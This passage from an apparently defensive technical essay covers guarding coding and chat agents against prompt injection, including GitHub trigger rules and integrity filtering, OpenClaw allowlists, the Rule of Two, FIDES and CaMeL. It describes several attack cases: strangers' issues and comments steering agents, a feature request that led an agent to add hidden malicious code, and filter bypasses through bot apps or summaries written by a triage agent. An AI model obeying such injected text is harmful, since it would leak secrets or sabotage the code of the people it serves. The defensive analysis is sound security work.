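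**Actor and event rules.** GitHub was restricting workflows by author before coding agents were common. Houwing (2026), in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*, recounts that GitHub began requiring approval for workflow runs from first-time contributors in 2021. In June 2026, GitHub put much more general rules into public preview. An administrator builds an allowlist, which GitHub checks before a run begins. Actor rules specify who can start workflows, and can name individual users, repository roles, apps, Copilot, or Dependabot, GitHub's dependency-update bot. Event rules specify which events can start them, such as a push of new code or a pull request.

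The `if` condition in OpenWrt's workflow offers little protection against someone who can edit the workflow file, and putting the gate outside the file solves this problem. Before the new rules, GitHub ran a workflow from the version of the file in the commit that triggered it, so an attacker with access to the repository could change the condition. In its security roadmap, GitHub (2026) gave a different reason for moving such settings out of workflow files, saying that they are hard to audit and easy to get wrong when spread over many files.

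Actor rules also let an administrator separate permission to change code from permission to start workflows, which GitHub by default gives to anyone with write access. The contractor can then change code without being able to start workflows. *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* (Smith, 2026) explains that the version GitHub made generally available on 17 September can also target single files. A team could restrict its deployment workflow to a few named people and let every contributor run the tests.

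Event rules are necessary because the same account can trigger events with very different consequences. When a stranger sends a pull request from a fork (their own copy of the repository), the ordinary `pull_request` event starts a workflow that can only read the repository and has no access to its secrets, such as passwords and keys. In 2020, GitHub added the `pull_request_target` event so that workflows could label and comment on such pull requests. According to Houwing, this event runs the project's own workflow with access to secrets and a token (a temporary credential) that can write to the repository. If that workflow runs code from the fork, the stranger's code may be able to steal the secrets.

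GitHub plans to block `pull_request_target` by default in all public repositories from 2 December 2026, a month later than it first intended. Owners who need the event can explicitly allow it. GitHub also scheduled two trial periods in November, each lasting two hours, so that owners could find out which workflows would break (*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026).

The rules have their own trial mode, called evaluate mode, in which GitHub records what a rule would have blocked but lets everything run. This is an advantage of gating in code, since an administrator can test a rule on weeks of real traffic before anyone depends on it. The test can reveal colleagues whom the rule would wrongly refuse, but not an attacker who would get through and hasn't tried yet. Smith notes that GitHub lists the mode as a feature of Enterprise Cloud, one of its paid plans, so smaller projects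 may have to write their rules without this trial.

### Gating a chat agent

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run themselves and talk to through chat services such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and Discord. A phone number has no equivalent of write access, so the harness has no tier to look up. Gating therefore depends almost entirely on $L$, the formula's list of named accounts, which someone has to build.

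OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* describes four policies the owner can choose for direct messages, including "disabled", "allowlist" and "open". Under "disabled", the agent ignores all direct messages. Under "allowlist", it blocks every sender who isn't already on the list. Under "open", anyone can message it, but the owner must also add a wildcard to the list, so that one careless setting isn't enough to make the agent public.

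The fourth policy, "pairing", is the default and lets the owner build the list as new people write in. When an unknown account writes, OpenClaw replies with a code and ignores the account until the owner approves that code. A friend can tell the owner the code in person or over the phone, so the owner knows which account belongs to the friend. OpenClaw saves approved accounts to a file and combines them with any list in the configuration.

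OpenClaw limits how far strangers can abuse this. A code expires after an hour, and sending more messages doesn't produce another until there is a new request. Each chat service can have at most three requests pending, which keeps strangers from sending the owner too many requests but presumably also lets three strangers delay a friend's request for up to an hour.

Pairing relies on the owner judging a person once. That is probably better than asking the owner to approve each message, because people soon approve messages without reading them. But it gives the owner only one chance to notice a problem, and if someone takes over an approved account a year later, it is still on the list.

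Groups have separate lists. One determines which groups the agent accepts, and another can restrict who may start it within an accepted group. OpenClaw checks the group policy and these lists before it checks whether the message mentions the agent or replies to it. A reply to one of the agent's messages counts as a mention, but it doesn't get an unlisted sender past the list. If a reply were enough, anyone in the group could start the agent once it had posted a message there.

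OpenClaw advises owners to choose a group's policy by who is in it, regardless of the channel type. An open policy is reasonable for a private family chat. In a room where strangers can join or post, it recommends either a list of allowed senders or a rule that people must mention the agent, though only the list stops a hostile stranger from starting the agent.

By default, all direct messages to an OpenClaw agent share one session, so if a second person is allowed to write to it, the first person's messages may still be in the context window when the agent answers the second. GitHub's gates mostly avoid this problem. OpenClaw recommends a separate session for each sender when several people can write to the agent, and separate installations for people who might attack one another. Another setting, context visibility, controls what quoted or forwarded text the agent receives.

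### Choosing the threshold

Write access is the usual threshold on GitHub, and there is a good reason for it. Call the set of things a person can already do $P(u)$, and the set of things the agent can do once that person has started it $A$. If

$$A \subseteq P(u)$$

then starting the agent gives the person no new power, however they word the request. Someone with write access can already change the code, so an agent that writes code for them is a convenience. For the stranger, the same agent would be a way to change code that they otherwise couldn't touch.

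To apply this test, an owner has to count everything the agent could do with its tools and credentials, however modest the task in its prompt. Microsoft (2026) notes that agents in these workflows commonly run with access to secrets, repository data and tools such as a command line. If an agent is meant only to summarise issues but has a key for publishing releases in its environment, only people trusted to publish releases should be able to start it. Requiring write access may then be too weak a check. If a team has used actor rules to limit deployment to two people, only those two should be able to start an agent that can deploy.

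An agent that responds to strangers can rarely pass a strict version of the test, since a stranger can't even label an issue. Owners can relax the test by considering the worst possible result and how easily they could undo it. A wrong label does little harm and takes a second to fix. The action's *Security* document takes this approach to `allowed_non_write_users`. It calls the setting a significant risk and recommends it only for workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as one that can only label issues.

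When an owner turns that setting on, Claude also tries to remove credentials from the environment of the programs it runs. Anthropic says this reduces the risk without eliminating it. The owner also has to supply a token, and should use the temporary one that GitHub generates for each job, because an attacker might be able to recover a long-lived personal token piece by piece over many runs.

GitHub gives similar advice for its integrity levels, which rank content rather than the people starting the agent. Triage workflows can accept newcomers' reports if they only classify them, while workflows that change code should act only on trusted input. This suggests using two agents with different thresholds. In the repository example, the stranger's issue could start a triage agent that can add a label and post a comment. The maintainer would read the result and decide whether to start the coding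 agent. If the label started the coding agent automatically, the stranger would in effect have started it, and the higher threshold would give little protection.

A low threshold also lets strangers spend the owner's money, because every run uses machine time and tokens. For this reason, GitHub Agentic Workflows can cap the number of runs in a given period. A cap limits the bill and the number of attempts an attacker gets, though it doesn't make any single run safer.

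The contractor is the hardest person to accommodate. Without write access, the contractor can't start Copilot, or Claude in its default configuration. Granting write access would let the contractor change the code directly, which the maintainer had decided against. Anthropic's exceptions list is meant for agents with extremely limited permissions, and an agent that fixes bugs needs more than that. A gate that accepted every "contributor" would admit the contractor, but also people who had only corrected a typo.

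The test suggests it would be simpler to let the contractor run an agent on their own fork, with their own credentials, and submit the result as an ordinary pull request. That agent can do only what the contractor can already do, and the maintainer reviews its work like any other.

### Bots

Bots cause events too, and a rule designed for people handles them badly. If an agent posts comments and new comments start the agent, it can keep replying to itself and running up charges until someone notices. Anthropic gives this as the reason Claude Code Action refuses bots unless the owner lists them. GitHub also warns that an issue opened by one Copilot automation could start another, and by default it holds back workflows on the resulting pull requests until a person with write access approves them.

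Permissions are also a poor guide to whether a bot is trustworthy. Claude Code Action doesn't check the permissions of a bot that the owner has listed. The list is the only check, so the bot needs neither write access nor installation in the repository. The owner can also use a wildcard to accept all bots. But anyone can create a GitHub app, and an app may be able to open issues or comment in a public repository, so a stranger whom the gate would refuse as a person could use an app to start Claude with a prompt of their choosing. The *Security* document therefore recommends an explicit list, and advises owners who need the wildcard to minimise the workflow's permissions.

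GitHub's actor rules handle this more neatly because apps, Copilot and Dependabot each have their own entry, so an administrator can allow one without the others. But allowing a bot by name only identifies the program that caused the event, and the dependency-update bot in the example still passes on other people's release notes. The maintainer might reasonably let that bot start an agent that runs the tests on each update and reports the result, but not the agent that can edit the code.

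## Removing low-trust content before the model reads it

A trigger gate checks only the person who starts the agent. When the maintainer asks the agent to fix the bug the stranger reported, the agent still fetches the whole issue thread, which by then may include more comments from the stranger and from people the maintainer doesn't know.

A context filter handles that text. Copilot cloud agent's filter checks only whether an author has write access. GitHub Agentic Workflows has a more elaborate filter, called integrity filtering, whose rules GitHub has published in detail.

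### Filtering by author or by wording

An alternative is to look for suspicious text, using fixed patterns or a model that scores each comment. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, an article by GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, argues that this solves only part of the problem. Attackers learn to rephrase an instruction, split it across several fields or surround it with harmless text. Maintainers have to keep deciding how strict the filter should be, and a strict filter rejects so many legitimate comments that it becomes unusable.

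Filtering by content is difficult because the attacker chooses the wording. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of injected instructions and each attempt is independent. An attacker who posts 100 variants then gets at least one past it with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, and somebody would probably notice a hundred strange comments. But an attacker with a copy of the classifier could test variants privately and post only the one that works. A filter based on authorship, like a trigger gate, stops every variant regardless of wording.

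Some harmful text also contains no instruction to detect. The stranger could write a comment that sounds like an experienced developer's, saying that the crash comes from certificate checking and that other projects fixed it by turning the check off. An agent that relied on this comment would write an insecure patch. A filter that looks for suspicious wording probably wouldn't flag it. Training the model to rank instructions may not help either, since the comment doesn't conflict with the maintainer's request.

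The third argument is that a filter can use existing approval decisions as evidence about content. Projects already review code before merging it, and maintainers sort through new issues. Using those decisions takes less work than asking someone to vet everything the agent reads.

Filtering out low-trust content, like gating, also loses messages from honest strangers, nearly all of which a filter that checks wording would keep. GitHub therefore uses integrity filtering on top of the content filtering built into coding agents, and gives maintainers several ways to let individual items through.

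### Five integrity levels

The agent reaches GitHub's data through an MCP gateway, a program that passes on tool calls and returns the results. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting models to tools.) When the agent asks for a list of issues, the gateway works out each issue's integrity level and returns only the issues that meet a minimum set by the workflow's owner. A second setting limits which repositories the agent can read. Neither setting can give the agent access beyond what its credentials allow.

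GitHub defines five levels, from highest to lowest. The last column gives its advice on when to use each as the minimum:

| Level | What has this level | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits reachable from the default branch, by any author | Agents that review or change code |
| Approved | Content by owners, members and collaborators; pull requests that don't come from a fork; everything in a private repository; recognised bots | Agents that change code or respond to maintainers |
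| Unapproved | Content by contributors and first-time contributors | Triage and planning |
| None | Content by first-timers and users with no association | Spam detection, with a person reviewing the output |
| Blocked | Content by users on a block list | Not available as a minimum |

A minimum lets through its own level and everything above it. At "approved", for example, the agent also receives merged content.

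A stranger's merged pull request ranks above the maintainer's own comment because someone with the power to merge has accepted the code, whereas a comment appears as soon as its author posts it. Setting the minimum trust level to "merged" therefore removes even the maintainer's issues and comments. That makes sense for an agent that refactors existing code, but it would prevent an agent assigned to fix a bug from reading the bug report.

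The levels depend on author association, so they share its weaknesses. A member's comments are "approved" even if that member can't change the repository. By GitHub's definitions, an attacker preparing a pull request could also presumably move from first-timer to first-time contributor, and so from "none" to "unapproved", by committing a file to a repository of their own. A minimum of "unapproved" is therefore better at keeping out throwaway accounts than determined attackers.

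It is easy to choose the wrong minimum for a triage agent. GitHub's *Maintaining Repos with Agentic Workflows* recommends "unapproved" for Repo Assist, a workflow that sorts new issues and pull requests, but also says that Repo Assist sees all incoming content so that nothing is silently ignored. These statements conflict because someone who has never contributed has no association with the repository, so any issue they file is rated "none" and the gateway would remove it. A maintainer who wants a triage agent to read everyone's reports has to set the minimum to "none" and rely on limiting what the agent can do.

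### Exceptions for people and single items

Author association is a crude measure, and owners can correct it in four ways, two of which apply to accounts. A list of trusted users raises everything they write to at least "approved", and a list of blocked users excludes everything they write, whatever the minimum.

The trusted list suits the contractor, who had no good way to pass the trigger gates, and GitHub gives contractors as an example of whom to put on it. Listing the contractor grants much less than write access would, because the contractor still can't change code or start the agent. It only lets the contractor's issues and comments reach the agent when the maintainer starts it.

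The other two corrections apply to individual issues and pull requests. The owner designates some GitHub labels as approval labels, such as "human-reviewed", and others as refusal labels, such as "needs-security-review". Adding an approval label is an endorsement, an act by which a trusted person raises the integrity level of someone else's content. The endorsement covers only that item, not the author's later issues. A refusal label lowers an item's level to "none", even if a maintainer wrote it.

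These corrections can conflict, so their order matters. Let $a$ be the author of item $x$, and let $b$ be the base level that the item gets from author association, merge status and whether the repository is private. With a block list $B$ and a trusted list $T$, the gateway uses the first line that applies:

$$I(x) = \begin{cases} \text{blocked} & \text{if } a \in B \\ \text{none} & \text{if } x \text{ has a refusal label} \\ \max(b, \text{approved}) & \text{if } a \in T \\ \max(b, \text{approved}) & \text{if } x \text{ has an approval label} \\ b & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

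The item reaches the agent if $I(x)$ is at or above the minimum. The maximum in the third and fourth lines ensures that an endorsement never lowers an item, so a merged commit by a trusted user stays "merged". Those two lines give the same result, so their order doesn't matter, but both must come after the lines that lower an item. Then, if two maintainers disagree about an issue and each adds their own label, the more cautious label applies.

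Labels apply to a whole issue or pull request, so they can't separate the useful comments in a thread from the bad ones. GitHub therefore offers reactions as an optional extra. A maintainer can give a thumbs-up or a heart to comments the agent should read, which raises them to "approved". A thumbs-down or a "confused" face lowers a comment to "none". Any user can react to a public comment, so by default the filter counts only reactions from owners, members and collaborators. Even so, a maintainer may approve a comment by mistake, because people already use a thumbs-up to mean "I agree" or "thanks".

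GitHub Next and GitHub's current reference describe the order of the rules differently. In GitHub Next's version, the filter starts with a trust level based on the author's association. Trusted users, approval labels and endorsing reactions can each raise it, then disapproving reactions lower it, and finally the block list overrides everything. In the current reference, the filter checks the block list first and stops if the author is on it. The outcome is the same, because both versions block a listed user's content regardless of the other rules.

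GitHub Next's account doesn't include refusal labels, which GitHub's draft specification for the gateway lists as a new addition. The current reference includes them but doesn't place reactions in its order. Neither account directly covers an issue that has both a refusal label and a maintainer's thumbs-up. The refusal probably takes precedence, since GitHub says it overrides any promotion.

GitHub Next and the reference also differ on how a thumbs-down works. GitHub Next describes it as a cap on the item's level, while the reference describes it as setting the level to a value the owner can configure. The two are equivalent with the default value, "none", but one of the reference's examples changes the value to "unapproved". If the reference is taken literally, a maintainer's thumbs-down would then raise a stranger's comment from "none" to "unapproved". GitHub almost certainly intends a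 cap, but an owner who changes this setting should test it first.

### Six issues

Suppose a public repository has six open issues. The owner has put the contractor and a partner developer on the trusted list. Both have had code merged before, so their base level is "unapproved". The newcomer and the blocked user have no association with the repository. The last three columns show whether the agent receives each issue at three possible minimums:

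| Issue by | Base level | What decides | Final level | Approved | Unapproved | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A member | Approved | Base level | Approved | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The contractor, on the trusted list | Unapproved | Trusted list | Approved | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A newcomer, with an approval label | None | Approval label | Approved | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The partner, trusted, with a refusal label | Unapproved | Refusal label | None | No | No | Yes |
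| A blocked user, with an approval label | None | Block list | Blocked | No | No | No |
| An ordinary contributor | Unapproved | Base level | Unapproved | No | Yes | Yes |

The agent receives three issues at "approved", four at "unapproved" and five at "none". At "merged" it would receive none of them.

At the "approved" setting, the filter lets through the newcomer's issue but blocks the regular contributor's. The contributor has a longer record with the project, but a maintainer has looked at the newcomer's issue and nobody has vouched for the contributor's. This is the right result if the filter is meant to select content that a trusted person wrote or checked.

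An agent with a minimum of "none" still receives the partner's issue, although a maintainer would reasonably expect the "do-not-automate" label to keep it away from every agent. This is deliberate, as GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification* includes a test that requires it. Only the block list excludes content at every setting, and it applies to accounts, so the owner can't hide a single issue from an agent whose minimum is "none".

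Filtering works differently for commands that the workflow runs before the agent starts, such as using GitHub's command-line tool to download all open issues into a file. GitHub filters these commands through a proxy that applies only the minimum and the repository limit. The proxy judges content by its base level alone, ignoring both user lists and both kinds of label, because the workflow reads those settings only after the proxy has started.

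With a minimum of "unapproved", the proxy would let through four of the six issues, as the gateway would, but not the same four. The proxy would let through the partner's issue despite its refusal label and remove the newcomer's despite the maintainer's approval. With a minimum of "none", it would let through even the blocked user's issue. An agent that read the downloaded file would receive content that the gateway would have removed. Owners who rely on labels or the block list should have the agent fetch issues itself.

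### Context visibility in chat

The chat agent OpenClaw filters context separately from its trigger gate. Its context visibility setting controls which supplemental text reaches the model along with the message that triggered the agent. This text includes the message someone is replying to, quoted text, earlier messages in the thread, and information about forwarded messages.

Suppose a group contains both family members and strangers, and only the family can start the agent. A stranger posts a long message about a parcel, and a family member replies to it with "Can you sort this out?" OpenClaw has three settings:

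| Setting | What it keeps | What the model receives in the example |
|---|---|---|
| `all` (default) | All supplemental text | The request, the stranger's message and the earlier thread |
| `allowlist` | Text by senders on the active allowlists | The request and the family's earlier messages |
| `allowlist_quote` | The same, plus one explicitly quoted reply | As above, plus the stranger's message about the parcel |

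Under `allowlist`, the agent can't tell what "this" refers to. The third setting solves the problem by treating the reply as a sign that the family member wants the agent to read the quoted message. The reply works rather like an approval label on that message, but people quote messages for many reasons, including to ask whether they are scams, so a quotation is much weaker evidence of trust than a "human-reviewed" label.

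OpenClaw's filter only checks whether a sender is on a list, with no levels of trust. That is probably enough for a family chat, which has no equivalent of a merged commit. The owner can choose a different setting for each channel or room. But if a room's policy lets any member start the agent, there may be no list to filter by, so the stricter settings presumably do little.

Under the default setting, `all`, an OpenClaw agent behind a strict trigger gate still reads strangers' messages. If a researcher reports only that the model can read quoted or older text from senders who aren't on the list, OpenClaw treats the report as a suggestion for hardening the configuration, not a vulnerability. To count as a security problem, the report must show that someone crossed a trust boundary. This policy is defensible because reading a message isn't the same as obeying it, but the default configuration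 relies on the model to ignore instructions in those messages.

### Secrecy and integrity labels

GitHub built its five levels on decentralised information flow control, or DIFC. Information flow control attaches labels to data and uses them to decide where the data can go. In older, centralised versions, a single authority decides what is secret and what is trustworthy. *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) describes a model for systems whose users don't trust one another or share an authority. Users can give data to a program they don't trust, such as a downloaded applet, and still control where the program sends it. They can also decide for themselves when to release their own data.

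The decentralised version fits GitHub well because maintainers have authority only over their own projects. An approval in one repository shouldn't make a comment trustworthy in another, so GitHub Next's example tag, `approved:myorg/web-app`, includes the repository's name.

In a DIFC system, every piece of data has two labels, each of which is a set of tags, and so does every agent. The secrecy label $S$ records where data came from, so a file from a private repository has a tag naming that repository. The integrity label $I$ records how far to trust the data, or, for an agent, the minimum that it requires. Data can flow from $x$ to $y$ if

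$$S(x) \subseteq S(y) \quad \text{and} \quad I(x) \supseteq I(y)$$

When an agent reads data, information flows from the data to the agent. The agent must therefore have every secrecy tag the data has, and the data must have every integrity tag the agent requires. When the agent writes, information flows the other way, so the destination must have all of the agent's secrecy tags and can't require an integrity tag the agent lacks.

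The two comparisons run in opposite directions because secrecy rules prevent leaks, while integrity rules keep untrusted content away from agents that could act on it. A secret can safely move somewhere more restricted, but not somewhere less restricted. A trustworthy comment can safely go to a spam detector that reads everything, but spam shouldn't go to an agent that edits code.

The tags produce a ranking if each level keeps the tags of the levels below it. For example, a contributor's comment might have {unapproved}, a member's comment {unapproved, approved}, and a merged commit {unapproved, approved, merged}. An agent whose minimum is "approved" requires {unapproved, approved}, so the member's comment and the merged commit pass, but the contributor's comment fails. If a maintainer endorses the contributor's comment, it gains the "approved" tag and passes too.

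Two separate pieces of software do this work. A guard assigns the labels and contains all the rules specific to one source of data, such as the rule that a collaborator's review comment is "approved". A reference monitor then compares the sets and removes any content that fails. The monitor treats tags only as strings of characters, so replacing `approved:myorg/web-app` with `banana` everywhere would not change its decisions.

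This separation keeps the monitor small, and its code can stay the same when GitHub adds a new source. Supporting Jira, a program for tracking tasks, would require a new guard that labels Jira's data, but no change to the existing comparison. Rules for different sources should also combine safely.

The monitor can't catch a guard's mistakes. If Zed's developers are right about the bug in GitHub's author associations, a guard would label some newcomers' pull requests one level too low, and the monitor would hide them from a triage agent set to "unapproved". That mistake makes the filter too strict, but a bug that gave a stranger too high an association could let hostile text through.

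A good guard also needs reliable information about authors. Every GitHub comment comes with an account and that account's relationship to the repository, but a web page that the agent opens to look up an error message has neither. GitHub's filter covers what the agent fetches through GitHub's own tools. A guard for the wider web would need some other basis for trust.

### Summaries, secrets and stolen accounts

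*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends supplementing access control, which allows or denies requests for access, with information flow control, which follows data as it moves through a system. GitHub's filter uses labels from information flow control, but mostly to allow or deny access. Once an item passes the filter, its label doesn't determine the label of what the agent writes next.

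That leaves a gap when one agent reads another's output. Suppose a triage agent with a minimum of "none" reads the stranger's issue and posts a summary. GitHub treats content from its recognised bots, including `github-actions`, as "approved". If the summary appears under that account, a coding agent with a minimum of "approved" will receive it, including anything the stranger got the triage agent to repeat, even though the filter would have removed the original issue. The same problem arises if the triage agent can add an approval label, so owners should reserve those labels for people.

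Systems that track labels through a whole task avoid this. In *SPA* (2026), the output of a model that processes untrusted text takes the lowest integrity of any of its inputs. A summary of a low-integrity email is therefore also low-integrity, so an attacker's text can't become more trusted by passing through the model. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes the same principle of labelling derived data conservatively, and Microsoft's research system FIDES also follows it.

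Tracking which parts of the context influenced a given sentence is hard, because a model reads its context as one stream. The cautious approach is to assume that all of them did, but then one comment by a stranger lowers the integrity of everything the agent does afterwards. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that the label on an agent's context can quickly become too restrictive for this reason. Filtering avoids the problem by keeping the comment out of the context, but the agent also loses anything useful in it.

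GitHub acknowledges two further limits. The first, according to GitHub Next, is that the system records that data came from a private repository but doesn't yet stop the agent from sending it somewhere it shouldn't go. An agent that can read a private repository and post in a public one could therefore leak private data.

GitHub's *gh-aw-mcpg* (2026), the documentation for the gateway's code, does, however, describe a policy under which an output channel accepts writes only from agents with matching secrecy labels. If the agent can read all repositories, which is the default, the recommended policy accepts any label. If the owner limits the agent to certain repositories, it accepts those repositories' labels. Either way, the channel seems to accept anything the agent could read from GitHub, so the policy wouldn't prevent the leak unless the owner wrote a narrower one. GitHub Next says that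 enforcing secrecy across GitHub, Jira, Slack and other sources is planned.

The second limit is that all trust in the system comes from maintainers. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account and posts malicious comments throughout the repository, the filter will label them all "approved". The attacker could also endorse text from other accounts.

Once somebody notices that a maintainer's account is compromised, a security team can quickly block it everywhere without editing any workflow. The organisation keeps a shared block list in a central variable, and GitHub combines it with each workflow's own list. Because the block list overrides every other rule, the agent also can't fetch the maintainer's older, legitimate comments or even merged commits. That is probably the right trade-off for a compromised account, at least until somebody has worked out when the attacker got in.

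Until then, the filter does not protect against that account, and GitHub relies on its other defences to contain the damage. These include a network firewall, a sandbox around the agent, and a rule that the agent can make only the kinds of change the workflow declared in advance. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes an architecture in which each layer limits the effects of failures in the layers above it.

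## Limiting what the agent can do instead of whom it hears

The defences described so far are meant to keep a stranger's instructions from reaching the model or to train the model not to obey them. The rival view is that some instructions will always get past both kinds of defence, so designers should limit in advance the harm those instructions can do.

The best argument for this view is that agents are often useful because they read strangers' text. The maintainer runs the agent to fix a bug the stranger reported, which it can't do if a filter removes the report. An agent that answers email or compares hotels also mostly reads text by people its owner has never met. Because filtering would stop these agents from doing their work, they depend on the model's training to resist prompt injection. OpenAI's training made successful attacks much rarer, but they are still too common for an agent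 with a key that can publish releases. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls prompt injection a fundamental, unsolved weakness of all language models.

Actions are also easier to control than text. An attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways, but an agent may have only a dozen tools, and the harness handles every request to use one. If the harness has no release key, the agent can't publish a release, whatever instructions the issue contains. This limit still works if an attacker has taken over the maintainer's account, or if the model has misunderstood a legitimate request.

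### The Rule of Two

Meta proposes a simple limit to use until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Within a session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant. A spam message contains an instruction to collect private emails and forward them to the attacker. The attack works only if the assistant has all three properties. If the assistant reads only messages from trusted senders, it never receives the instruction. If it has no access to the inbox, it has no private emails to collect. If a person must approve each outgoing message, that person will probably block the theft.

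The rule applies to a session because injected text stays in the context window and can influence anything the agent does later. If a task needs all three properties and the agent can't start again with a fresh window, Meta says the agent shouldn't run autonomously and needs a person to approve its actions or some other reliable check. An agent can sometimes change configuration partway through. It could, for example, research a question on the internet without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before opening internal systems.

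The repository agent has all three properties if it reads the stranger's issue, runs with the release key in its environment and can change the code. The maintainer can remove any one of them:

| Property removed | What the maintainer does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A | Filters out strangers' text and describes the bug to the agent | The agent can't read the original report or the discussion |
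| B | Runs the agent on a copy of the public code, without credentials | It can't run tests that need a private service |
| C | Lets the agent investigate and draft a patch, but approves every change | The maintainer has to review the work carefully |

Removing B doesn't make the agent harmless. Microsoft found an issue, disguised as a feature request, that got an agent to open a pull request adding hidden malicious code to a documentation site. The agent could search files, read them and propose changes, and the attack didn't depend on any secrets. The code would have harmed the site's visitors only if somebody had merged the change. Microsoft thinks the attacker was using a copy of the project to test what worked.

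Meta says the rule targets the most severe consequences of prompt injection and doesn't prevent lesser ones, such as misinformation in the agent's response. It also doesn't protect against the agent's own mistakes, and a person who approves warnings without reading them can defeat it.

### FIDES

The Rule of Two applies to a whole session, so one untrusted email restricts everything the agent does in that session. More elaborate systems decide whether to allow each action based on where the data that influenced it came from.

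*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, Microsoft's FIDES. It labels each piece of data to show whether it is trusted and who may read it, and the harness checks these labels before every tool call. FIDES can allow a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if the model chose it in a context free of untrusted data. It can also refuse to send information to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

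With these checks alone, an agent that read one untrusted email could no longer take consequential actions. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted data in variables. The planner, which is the model that chooses the actions, receives the variable's name but not its contents. Suppose a user asks for a summary of their top three emails, sent to a colleague on Slack:

1. The planner calls the tool that reads email. The harness stores the untrusted text in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name.
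2. The planner asks a second model to summarise whatever is in the variable. This model is quarantined, which means it can't call any tools. The harness stores its summary in another variable, also labelled untrusted.
3. The planner asks to send the second variable to the colleague.
4. The harness checks the request. The planner chose the tool and the recipient without seeing any untrusted text, so the harness inserts the summary and sends the message.

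A hostile email can still spoil the summary, for instance with an instruction to the quarantined model to leave it blank, but it can't change the recipient or make the planner take another action.

For some tasks, the planner has to learn something from the emails, such as whether anyone has asked for a meeting. It can ask the quarantined model and restrict the answer to yes or no. An attacker can't fit an instruction into a yes or no, so the owner may decide to let the planner see the answer and continue. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the meeting details into a variable, and the planner creates the calendar event without reading them. An attacker may still get a fake meeting into the calendar.

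Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated environments. They left out the restricted answers because most of the tasks didn't need them. The table shows their results with GPT-4o as the model. The attack counts exclude cases that the researchers thought the benchmark had misjudged, and the other columns give the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

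| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The policy checks stopped the attacks but reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. Hiding data in variables recovered some of that loss. Averaged equally across the four environments, the unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks, the ordinary agent with checks 42%, and FIDES with checks 50%. The loss is large, but better models reduce it. With checks on, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks using OpenAI's o1 and 41% using GPT-4o.

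Many of the failures were by design. Banking tasks often tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks the resulting payment because the file is untrusted. A model trained on the instruction hierarchy would have to judge whether those instructions fit the user's request. FIDES makes no such judgement, so it blocks the payment whether or not the file is malicious.

The zero also excludes some cases, including attacks that altered the agent's text without changing its actions or revealing confidential data. The researchers had to label the benchmark's data themselves, and they marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but outside a benchmark nobody knows in advance which fields attackers will use.

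### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) took the separation further in CaMeL, which came from Google DeepMind. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. A privileged model writes the whole plan as a short Python program before the system reads any untrusted data. Suppose the user wants to tell Bob about a meeting, and Bob's email address is somewhere in a chat channel:

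1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes three steps: read the channel, extract Bob's address, and send the message to that address.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, carries out the first step and records where the messages came from.
3. A quarantined model without tools finds the address. The interpreter stores it along with a record of its sources and of who may read it.
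4. Before sending the message, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, its arguments and their recorded origins, then allows or denies the call.

Someone who posts in the channel can't add a step to the program, but they can post a false address for Bob, and the correct plan would then send the message to the wrong person. A policy against taking recipients from untrusted sources prevents this. It also blocks the message when the address is genuine, because the genuine address comes from the same channel. The user would have to supply the address some other way.

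Independent tests support the basic design. According to *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), every model tested with CaMeL resisted all 105 AgentDojo attacks, even with policy enforcement turned off. Without its checks, FIDES let some attacks through because its planner can open a variable and read the contents, which CaMeL's privileged model cannot do. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL as substantially more secure on AgentDojo than three lighter defences, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* puts the loss for this family of defences, including FIDES and CaMeL, at up to 30% of completed tasks. With GPT-4o, FIDES had a larger loss in banking and Slack.

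CaMeL's main weakness is that the privileged model can't revise the plan after seeing what the tools return. It can write branches in advance, which may be enough for sending messages or booking a room. Debugging is harder to plan in advance, because the repository agent has to read the issue, run a test and look at the result before deciding where to look next. FIDES can handle such a task by letting the planner read the issue, but a person would then have to approve the code change.

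### Reducing the cost

Much of the follow-up work from 2026 tries to make these systems less restrictive. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* argues that earlier comparisons with unprotected agents were unfair to them. Real agents usually ask a person before doing anything consequential, but researchers scored the protected agents without any human help while effectively approving everything the unprotected agents did. A fairer comparison would count how often each agent has to ask for approval.

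Even basic label checks reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 on AgentDojo without reducing task completion. The researchers then built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner is given the labels and policies and can take them into account. Without human help, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES, and it reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

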